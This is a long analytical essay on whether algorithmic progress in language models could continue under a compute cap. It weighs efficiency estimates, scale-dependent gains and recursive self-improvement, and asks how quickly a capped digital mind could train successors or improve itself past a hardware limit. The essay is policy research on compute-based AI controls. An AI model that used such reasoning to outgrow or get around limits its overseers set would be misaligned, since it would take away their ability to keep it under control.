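In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that three similar estimates do not independently confirm the same trend. They are the halving time of about eight months from the 2024 paper, the threefold yearly gain from *The Price of Progress*, and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms now yield about a fourfold gain each year. According to Byrnes, the second concerns running costs and the other two concern training, and each has a different explanation.

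Byrnes thinks the eight-month figure comes mostly from growth in the size of training runs, which raised the benefit of a couple of older innovations. He suspects Amodei of counting some gains twice. For example, a company that keeps its chips busy 60 per cent of the time might buy more chips and see the figure drop to 40 per cent because of delays in the connections between them. If its engineers then get the figure back to 60 per cent, that is a real gain of 1.5 times, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at full value would be counting it twice by also crediting it to better software. Byrnes accepts that running costs have fallen and attributes this mainly to distillation, in which small models learn from the largest ones and so improve as the largest ones do.

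Better learning algorithms therefore account for little of the fall. Byrnes estimates that they have probably contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. His estimate excludes better data, faster code, the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and one correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

One reader replied that the 2024 paper includes many models of different sizes from after 2018, so its method should in principle be able to separate the effects of size and time. But the reader conceded that the result is very noisy because newer models are usually also larger. Another pointed out that Amodei gave a rate for the present and had not claimed fourfold gains in every past year. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress could be much faster now than in 2020, when there were presumably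 more easy gains to find.

One reader argued that distillation can only help once. After developers adopt it, small models improve no faster than the large ones they imitate, so it cannot explain a price that keeps falling. Byrnes answered with an example in which Alice distils an older Claude model into one with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils a newer and better Claude into one with only 40 billion. Bob's model scores as well as Alice's because it learned from a better model, so the price of that score has fallen even though the technique hasn't changed. I think Byrnes is right, but distillation can keep lowering the price only as long as somebody keeps building better models to distil.

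### Cheaper access and higher performance

A developer can use an efficiency gain to reach an old level of ability with less compute, or to reach a higher level with the same compute. In the simple formulas above these are equivalent, but in practice a technique can allow one without the other. Distillation, for instance, reduces the compute needed to reach an old level but cannot improve the best model, because there is no better model for it to learn from.

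Tadepalli (2026) makes a related distinction for AI systems that do research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Greater efficiency lets them do more of the tasks they can already do, while greater capability lets them do new ones. In standard economic models of research, the two are interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace one brilliant researcher. Reducing the compute needed for an existing level of ability would similarly let a capped mind think faster or run more copies of itself, but would not let it solve any problem that was beyond it before.

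Most of the data concern cheaper access:

| Estimate | What falls | Gain per year | What the data show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Training compute | 1.7 | Cheaper access to AlexNet's level |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Training compute | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | A fitted curve that implies both |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute | 6 (1 to 50) | Both, with a separate estimate for each |
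| Scher, 2023–2025 | Training compute | 16 or 60; overall guess 20 (2 to 200) | Cheaper access |
| Epoch AI's 2026 review | Training compute | 10 (2 to 50) | A judgement, mostly from evidence on cheaper access |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Price of running | 5 to 10, of which about 3 from algorithms | Cheaper access, with a separate test at fixed prices |
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters | More than 10 | The same ability in a smaller model |

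Scher says he measured only the compute needed to catch up. Catching up is easier than leading, because followers know the goal can be reached and can often train on the leader's output. His rate is the relevant one for a capped mind if others run much larger machines and share what they learn. If everyone were capped, there would be no leaders with larger machines to follow, and the question would be how much more ability a fixed compute budget could produce.

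Ho, Denain and colleagues have the best evidence on that question. Their formula implies that better software would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, if training compute were held constant. The most capable models improved by 0.55 points a year, but their training compute was also growing. At 0.3 points a year, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have taken three and a half years instead of under two and a half. As a check, they grouped models trained with nearly the same amount of compute and tracked the best scores in each group over time. Those scores rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, with a median of 0.4. But each group had only 3 to 10 models, and the smallest training runs used about 10^23 operations, which a mind limited to 10^15 FLOP/s would need more than three years to perform.

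Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured how fast scores rose when the price of running a model on the test stayed the same. On the difficult science questions, progress was only about half as fast as when the price could rise. It slowed much less on tests of mathematics and programming, possibly because reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, had raised those scores without directly adding to running costs. Over the same period, the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. A capped mind could not increase its spending like that. It would also be worse off than a customer with a fixed budget, who can buy more operations every year as chips get cheaper, while the mind's quota stays the same.

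## How much of that gain is available when computing power stays fixed

Most of these estimates cover years in which training runs grew about fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes the eight-month halving time mostly to that growth. He imagines an industry that adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then changes only the size of its models. If the Transformer's advantage over the older design is ten times as large at 2025 sizes as at 2018 sizes, the usual method would show a tenfold algorithmic gain over that period, even though nobody improved an algorithm and a mind on fixed hardware would have gained nothing.

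In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out how much of the real progress was like this. A scale-independent improvement that halves the compute needed for a training run of 10^15 FLOP also halves it for a run of 10^24 FLOP, while a scale-dependent one usually saves a larger share in the larger run.

### Taking a modern model apart

The researchers started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain came from placing the step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a sensible range before each attention calculation instead of after it. With the older placement, the model needed 1.87 times as much compute. It needed 1.67 times as much with an older rule for adjusting the weights,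 and 1.44 times as much with an older way of marking the order of words. Different schedules for slowing down the weight adjustments made less than 5 per cent difference.

These gains overlap. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing the pre-Transformer design, gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues found a 7.9-fold gain when they compared the complete modern model with the complete old one. They offer an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping parts one by one makes each new part look better than it is.

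They took rough figures from other research for three kinds of improvement they did not test: a 2-fold gain from sparse architectures, 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these in brings the total gain to about 76-fold. The rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 implies a 22,000-fold gain over roughly the same period, which leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained at this model size.

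### Where the rest went

The older design was the LSTM, a network that reads a text in order and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer compares the words with each other directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss = 1.9 + A ÷ C^α

The 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which seems a small difference until one works out how much extra compute it takes to halve the removable part of the loss:

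Transformer: 2^(1 ÷ 0.093) ≈ 1,700 times as much

LSTM: 2^(1 ÷ 0.067) ≈ 31,000 times as much

Each halving therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 18 times larger. The advantage was a factor of 7.9 at the loss used for the swapping experiments and 29 at a lower loss. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77. By contrast, later improvements to the Transformer help by about the same modest factor at every size, since a version with four older components restored had nearly the same slope as the modern one.

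The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers split compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model rather than on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The old advice did little harm in small training runs, but the harm grew with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction using the published formulas, but they do not know how many developers had followed the old advice.

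Extending everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, gives:

352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (corrected recipe) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, logarithms are the fair way to measure each change's share. The two scale-dependent changes account for log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360), or 88 per cent, of the total gain.

A developer on a fixed budget gets each of these two gains only once, and the size of each depends on the budget. Gundlach and colleagues think a developer who always trained with 10^16 operations might have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms in a decade. Hardware that followed Moore's law would have improved 32-fold in the same time.

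Scale dependence also means that when two minds adopt the same new method, the one with the larger quota benefits more. A tenfold difference in hardware can therefore become a more than tenfold difference in effective compute. It is less clear whether the difference in ability also grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers on a small fixed budget with those whose budgets keep growing. The gap in loss shrinks because everyone is approaching the same floor, but on some other measures the largest models extend their lead indefinitely.

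### How solid the extrapolation is

The 3,360 figure is very uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and the calculation extends the fitted lines from those tiny models across several orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, reviewing an earlier version for Epoch AI, called this "heroically extrapolating". If the measured difference between the two slopes is off by up to 25 per cent in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. That range assumes the curves are right at 10^16 FLOP, which is within the range of the experiments. Without that assumption, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

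The share of progress from the two scale-dependent changes has been steadier than the total. It was close to 90 per cent in the conference version, and it was still most of the progress when Gundlach and colleagues varied the slopes. A more serious worry is that a well-tuned LSTM might do better than this one did, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. However, Droppo and Elibol had already found in 2021 that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech.

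Josephson and his team reached a similar conclusion by another route. On a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three improvements that help at every size gave a combined gain of 3.5. From published results, they put the gain from the Transformer at 10 to 50 in large runs. They give multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, as an example of an improvement that a small model can miss out on. It reduces the memory a model needs while running. Researchers first tried it on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed of little use. It became important only when models grew. A mind on a small machine may not have the problem that such an improvement solves.

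### Progress compared with what?

If the gains from algorithmic improvements depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues compare the same series of increasingly large sparse Transformers with both LSTMs and ordinary Transformers. Efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, because the gain from switching to the Transformer increases with model size. It grows by 0 per cent a year relative to ordinary Transformers, because sparseness improves efficiency by a factor of 2 at every size.

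Further gains for a mind under a compute cap are best measured against the software it already runs. An AI system built today is almost certainly some kind of Transformer, so it already benefits from the largest improvement in the historical record.

The 0 per cent figure assumes that the factor of 2 is constant, and there is good reason to doubt that. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports on more than 300 training runs that measured how much more efficient sparse architectures are. Their advantage grew steadily with compute, and a 17.5-billion-parameter model built to test the paper's formula for this advantage was more than 7 times as efficient as an ordinary one. Sparse models may therefore have been improving relative to ordinary Transformers, but again because they were getting larger.

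### Two estimates with compute held constant

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, estimates how fast algorithms would have improved if nobody had trained larger models. It uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, which gave larger gains than the current one. On those figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with training budgets growing as they did, doubling about every 7 months. If every training run had been held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

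Most of the gain behind the 13-month doubling time comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. Forethought estimates that this change alone gives about a 28-fold gain for a run of 10^17 FLOP, and it would give more at 10^18. All other changes together can therefore have contributed at most 155 ÷ 28, or about 5.5-fold, in eight years. That is less than 24 per cent a year, or a doubling time of more than three years. The 13-month figure describes a typical eight years only if a change as important as the Transformer comes along about that often.

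Neither calculation gives much information about data, which may matter more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) tested the two separately. They trained models using combinations of public designs, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, and public collections of training text from the same years. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection came from a much larger sweep of the web, filtered by a program that had learned which pages improve a model. They used up to 10^19 FLOP for training and tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

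At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute gain of a factor of 12.0, and six years of better designs gave a factor of 3.7. Measured jointly, they gave a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the whole period, well below the 44 or so that comes from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han report that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, but they mean that the improvements roughly add up in points on the test, not that the compute gains multiply.

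They give several reasons why their rate is lower than the usual threefold estimate. Their runs were too small to benefit from many improvements. They didn't test better ways of splitting text or ways to run a finished model with less compute, and harder tests, such as coding, might have given different results. They also argue that much research on model design was never mainly about efficiency. Large training runs used to break down or run out of memory, and designers found ways to prevent that. Companies need those fixes as their clusters grow, but most of them would be useless to a mind running on fixed hardware.

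Better data is more promising for such a mind. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for bad data, while a large model can learn from nearly everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study Forethought cites, found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, a mind under a low compute cap would still benefit from filtering when larger minds no longer do. But filtering the same web pages more and more carefully must eventually stop helping, and Patel and Han did not test text written by other models.

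### A race on one machine

METR (2026) describes a public contest that comes close to directly testing how much algorithms can improve on fixed hardware. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model to a set loss as fast as they can on the same eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

That is much faster than 1.57 a year, but the contestants started far behind good laboratories, and the early entries mostly caught up with what those laboratories already knew. METR sorted the 77 record-breaking entries by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported directly from published research or existing software contributed a factor of 6.7 to the 31-fold gain, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. A capped mind could have a similar burst of improvement only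 if its software was out of date.

Whitfill and Gundlach each analyzed progress since the original GPT-2 of 2019, and both estimate that the number of operations needed for training fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Whitfill estimates that training time on fixed hardware fell much further, by a factor of 707 in total, because programmers also kept the chips busier and used shorter number formats. That larger gain would be possible under a cap on chips but not under a cap on operations.

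In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach also finds progress of about 1.6 a year with data and model size held fixed. This matches Patel and Han's 1.57 partly by coincidence, because their figure includes better data. Better designs alone gave them only 1.24.

### Five years under a cap

These rates lead to very different training times for a single mind with a quota of 10^15 FLOP/s. With the methods available at the start, it would need 32 years to train a successor using 10^24 operations. If it waited five years while others found and published better methods, training a successor of the same ability would then take 32 years divided by the fifth power of the yearly gain.

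| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | Gain after five years | New training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The MIRI draft's assumption | 243 | 48 days |
| 1.9 (doubling every 13 months) | Forethought, at 10^18 FLOP | 25 | 15 months |
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, data and designs | 9.5 | 3.3 years |
| 1.24 | Patel and Han, designs only | 2.9 | 11 years |

At the highest rate, the cap would soon barely limit this mind, because a 32-year project would take only seven weeks. At a rate of 1.57 a year, the mind would have to give up its whole quota for more than three years. But even at the lowest rate, it would finish sooner if it waited five years than if it started immediately.

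None of these rates comes from large training runs of a fixed size. The threefold rate comes from a period when training runs were growing. Forethought's applies to runs of 10^18 FLOP, which this mind could complete in 17 minutes, and Patel and Han's to runs of at most 10^19, which would take it less than three hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP is at least a hundred thousand times larger. Scale-dependent improvements would be worth more in such a run, and careful filtering of data might be worth less, so the rates from small runs could be too low or too high. Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted to compare how much ability rises at fixed budgets of different sizes, which would help to settle this, but they had too few models of different sizes.

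The table also covers only training a successor from scratch, so it gives no rate at which an emulated brain could become more efficient.

### Reasons the gain could be larger

All the experiments above concern the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. None covers reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han themselves say produced much of the progress of the last two years. Its effect at a fixed level of compute is hard to judge. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours for what they call the first large systematic study of how reinforcement learning scales. Performance rose along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Many choices of method changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while others, including using a larger model, raised the ceiling.

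A larger model needs more operations per word, so the last finding is bad news for a mind with a small quota. Forethought gives another reason to expect reinforcement learning to depend on scale. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded, so a model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. But Forethought admits that there is no conclusive evidence, and no one has published a curve for reinforcement learning like the ones for LSTMs and Transformers. There is also some evidence against a strong dependence on scale. Ho pointed out in February 2026 that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. However, companies publish little about how much compute they use after the first stage of training, so training compute may have grown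 more than it appears.

The available gain also depends on how high the cap is. Forethought argues that researchers can find some improvements only when they have enough compute to see the benefit. They have probably found most of the good ideas at levels of compute where people have worked for years, but may have found almost none at levels that the largest machines have only just reached. By this argument, a mind capped at 10^15 FLOP/s would have fairly well-explored methods, whereas one at Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s might still have many large gains to find. We could then infer very little about the higher cap from the 155-fold estimate for runs of 10^18 FLOP.

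Past research may also be a poor guide to what people would find if computing power stopped growing. Companies that expect a larger cluster next year have more reason to look for methods that improve with size than for ones that help only on the machine they have. Under a permanent cap, they would presumably put more effort into the second kind. Ho thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found them already. That argument is reasonable for small improvements, which thousands of researchers look for every year, but weaker for rare, large ones. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, 72 per cent of the logarithmic gain came from a single design change, and an average over one such event is no basis for predicting when the next will come or how large it will be.

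Byrnes expects the next gain to be very large because he thinks language models will eventually give way to a different kind of AI that needs little training data and very little compute to reach human-level ability. This is a personal expectation, and his evidence on language models neither supports it nor rules it out. If he is right, a compute quota based on the needs of today's models would be far too high for the new kind of AI, however slowly today's models were improving when the quota was set.

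## Whether improvement can feed on itself under a cap

The five-year calculation assumed that other people would find better methods at a steady rate. A digital mind could also do the research itself. If better software made it a better researcher, it would find the next improvement sooner, and the yearly gain would keep growing. If this feedback loop were strong enough, it would make a hardware cap nearly useless, however slow progress was when the cap took effect.

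### The loop, step by step

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems that can do all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. When the systems discover a more efficient algorithm, the same chips can run more copies of them or run them faster. This larger or faster workforce then finds the next improvement. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

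Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three times as many papers, the two researchers need three months to write all six. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

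Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 8 months, however many there are. Taken literally, this means infinite progress in 8 months. Real progress would reach physical limits first, but it could be very large by then. Eth and Davidson call this kind of accelerating progress a software intelligence explosion.

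Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime. Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, the returns to research, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and if r is 3, each takes 37 per cent less time.

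A loop too weak to accelerate can still produce a large gain. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year. But a one-month first doubling assumes a workforce equivalent to millions of excellent human researchers, running on the data centres of a large AI company.

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the figure to between 1 and 4, because these estimates leave out improvements made after training and most new capabilities. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more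 hardware every year in the period the data cover. Both adjustments are rough judgements. Since 1 is in the middle of the final range, we can't tell from it whether the loop would accelerate on fixed hardware.

### Experiments need hardware

The second adjustment reflects the main objection to the idea, which is that researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new algorithm works, and training takes compute. If the compute for experiments stays the same, a thousand extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

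Economists describe cases like this with a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of research, K is the compute available for experiments and L is labour, meaning the thinking that goes into research. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, compute and labour are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

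Set K, L and Y to 1 for today's values, then keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears. What remains is the maximum speed:

Y_max = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 0.5), this gives:

ρ = −0.2: 0.5^(−5) = 32

ρ = −0.4: 0.5^(−2.5) ≈ 5.7

In the first case, an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. In the second case, the limit is about 6 times.

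| ρ | Maximum speed of research | Speed with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 18 |
| 0 | No limit | 32 |

These are limits on speed, so ability could still keep rising. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, research at a constant speed produces smaller and smaller gains. Critics at Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing, and argued that it would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

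Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the economic estimates, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15, often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, rather than making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one.

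He also thinks the implied limits are implausibly low. Unlimited clever labour could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of code. Manufacturing has few equivalents to this; a washing-machine factory, for example, can't learn much by building very small washing machines. Researchers also need only one good way around the bottleneck. If large experiments need too much compute, they can work on scaffolding or data instead.

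Davidson's most important reply for a capped mind is that research depends on experiments rather than on compute itself, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Labour and experiments then both double, which doubles the formula's output for any value of ρ, so the limit disappears because neither input is fixed.

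A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and that their number doesn't grow because developers also use efficiency gains to improve the largest runs. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good argument about companies, but it is less reassuring for a mind with a quota of 10^15 FLOP/s, which would need 32 years for a single experiment of 10^24 operations. Such a mind could do useful research on large models only by extrapolating from smaller ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, and an experiment a thousandth of the size would take the mind about 12 days.

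Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He treats α, the weight on compute, as less important than ρ and sets it at 0.5 throughout, but the maximum speed is very sensitive to it. At ρ = −0.2, raising α to two-thirds lowers the maximum speed from 32 to 7.6, and reducing α to one-quarter raises it to 1,024.

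### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how replaceable compute is in AI research itself. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their model of progress is:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and dA/dt is how fast it improves. F is research effort, which combines compute and labour through the production function above. The exponent φ determines whether past progress makes the next proportional gain easier (above 1) or harder (below 1), and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

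Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and progress explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, a fixed compute budget limits F, and progress explodes only when φ alone exceeds 1. But if φ were that high, a constant number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

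Their first estimate of σ is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms shifted their spending towards it, as one would expect if compute can do the work of researchers. For the second estimate, they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models kept growing, but the firms still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace them. This estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

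So the same 27 yearly observations support both sides, depending on what counts as an experiment. The first version uses better data, but adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct. Both versions assume that each firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the question as unsettled and as the empirical crux of the debate.

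The survey also distinguishes a system that can improve itself repeatedly from one that can do so without limit. It cites a theoretical argument by Zenil that a language model training on its own output cannot improve without limit unless new information keeps arriving from outside or the system gains the ability to build symbolic models. A capped mind would have a source of new information if it could read, run experiments and talk to others, but might not if it were sealed off from the world.

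### What researchers could have found under a cap

About half of the 36 past innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. About half would also have been possible if each project had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2. Nine needed hardly any operations. Most of these nine were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a whole model to find out whether they worked.

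Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His caps apply to each researcher or developer separately, though, and the world has a great many of those. For one mind with a quota of 10^15 FLOP/s, the published experiments alone would have taken:

| Innovation | Operations | Time at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 11 hours |
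| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 7 days |
| Grouped-query attention, which saves memory (2023) | 1.9 × 10^21 | 22 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.3 years |
| DeepSeek's sparse architecture (2024) | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.8 years |
| Training a model to predict several words at once (2024) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 12 years |

The catalogue counts every innovation equally, so half of its entries don't necessarily account for half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the historical gain they could account for to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The Transformer is among the entries that took the least compute, and the Chinchilla correction is among those that took the most. A strict cap would therefore have allowed the most valuable discovery on the list but might have prevented or delayed the second most valuable. Nine other entries are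 ways to spread training over many chips, and a mind with a single chip would have little use for most of them.

The 11-hour figure for the Transformer is misleading on its own. Like all of Barnett's figures, it omits failed attempts and later checks, and it also omits the years of earlier research that the design built on. A more efficient researcher might still have managed with less.

Discoveries have also been taking more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the hardware used for the experiments roughly doubled each year. Barnett found hardware figures for 23 of the innovations. Seven of these, all from between 2014 and 2021, used about one H100's worth of capacity or less. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will come from a laboratory with about 1,000 H100s. Part of the growth may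 reflect researchers using whatever hardware they have.

### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the loop from current data. AI systems could keep speeding up their own progress with no growth in human labour or compute if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

The first is the return to research, similar to Eth and Davidson's r. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much ability rises with efficiency. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, and estimate this number at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third is how much each extra point raises research effort. It has to be greater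 than:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each additional point therefore has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gains at only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point.

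The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is one of the least certain numbers in the field. The table repeats the calculation with two other rates from earlier sections, still assuming that research effort triples each year. The loop accelerates if its strength is above 1.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Productivity gain needed per point | Strength of the loop at 9% a point | Strength at 4% a point |
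|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (Patel and Han, small training runs) | 37% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 3 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 (Epoch AI's 2026 review) | 7% | 1.2 | 0.59 |

The loop would already be accelerating if we use the highest rate and the engineers' own estimate, but it is far from accelerating at the rate measured in small training runs. The row for small training runs probably best matches a mind on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the productivity gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

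Other signs suggest that AI is contributing more. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The paper also compares choices that Claude and human researchers made during research projects. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Neither figure measures how fast algorithms improved, and engineers can merge more code without making proportionally more discoveries.

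Direct evidence on training code is more mixed. Whitfill and Wu note that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and test algorithms, found changes that cut the time to train a language model by 1 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but usually fail at complex debugging.

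METR also tried AI agents on the public training race. Contestants told METR that human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but had nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, so a better agent or a luckier run might have got further. But it fits a pattern Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which agents quickly use up the easy improvements and then find very little.

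If AI can improve only part of the software, progress may come in a short burst. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency less than doubles. Cutting it by a factor of 1,000 instead would barely help further. Self-improvement would stall until AI learned to improve the other process as well.

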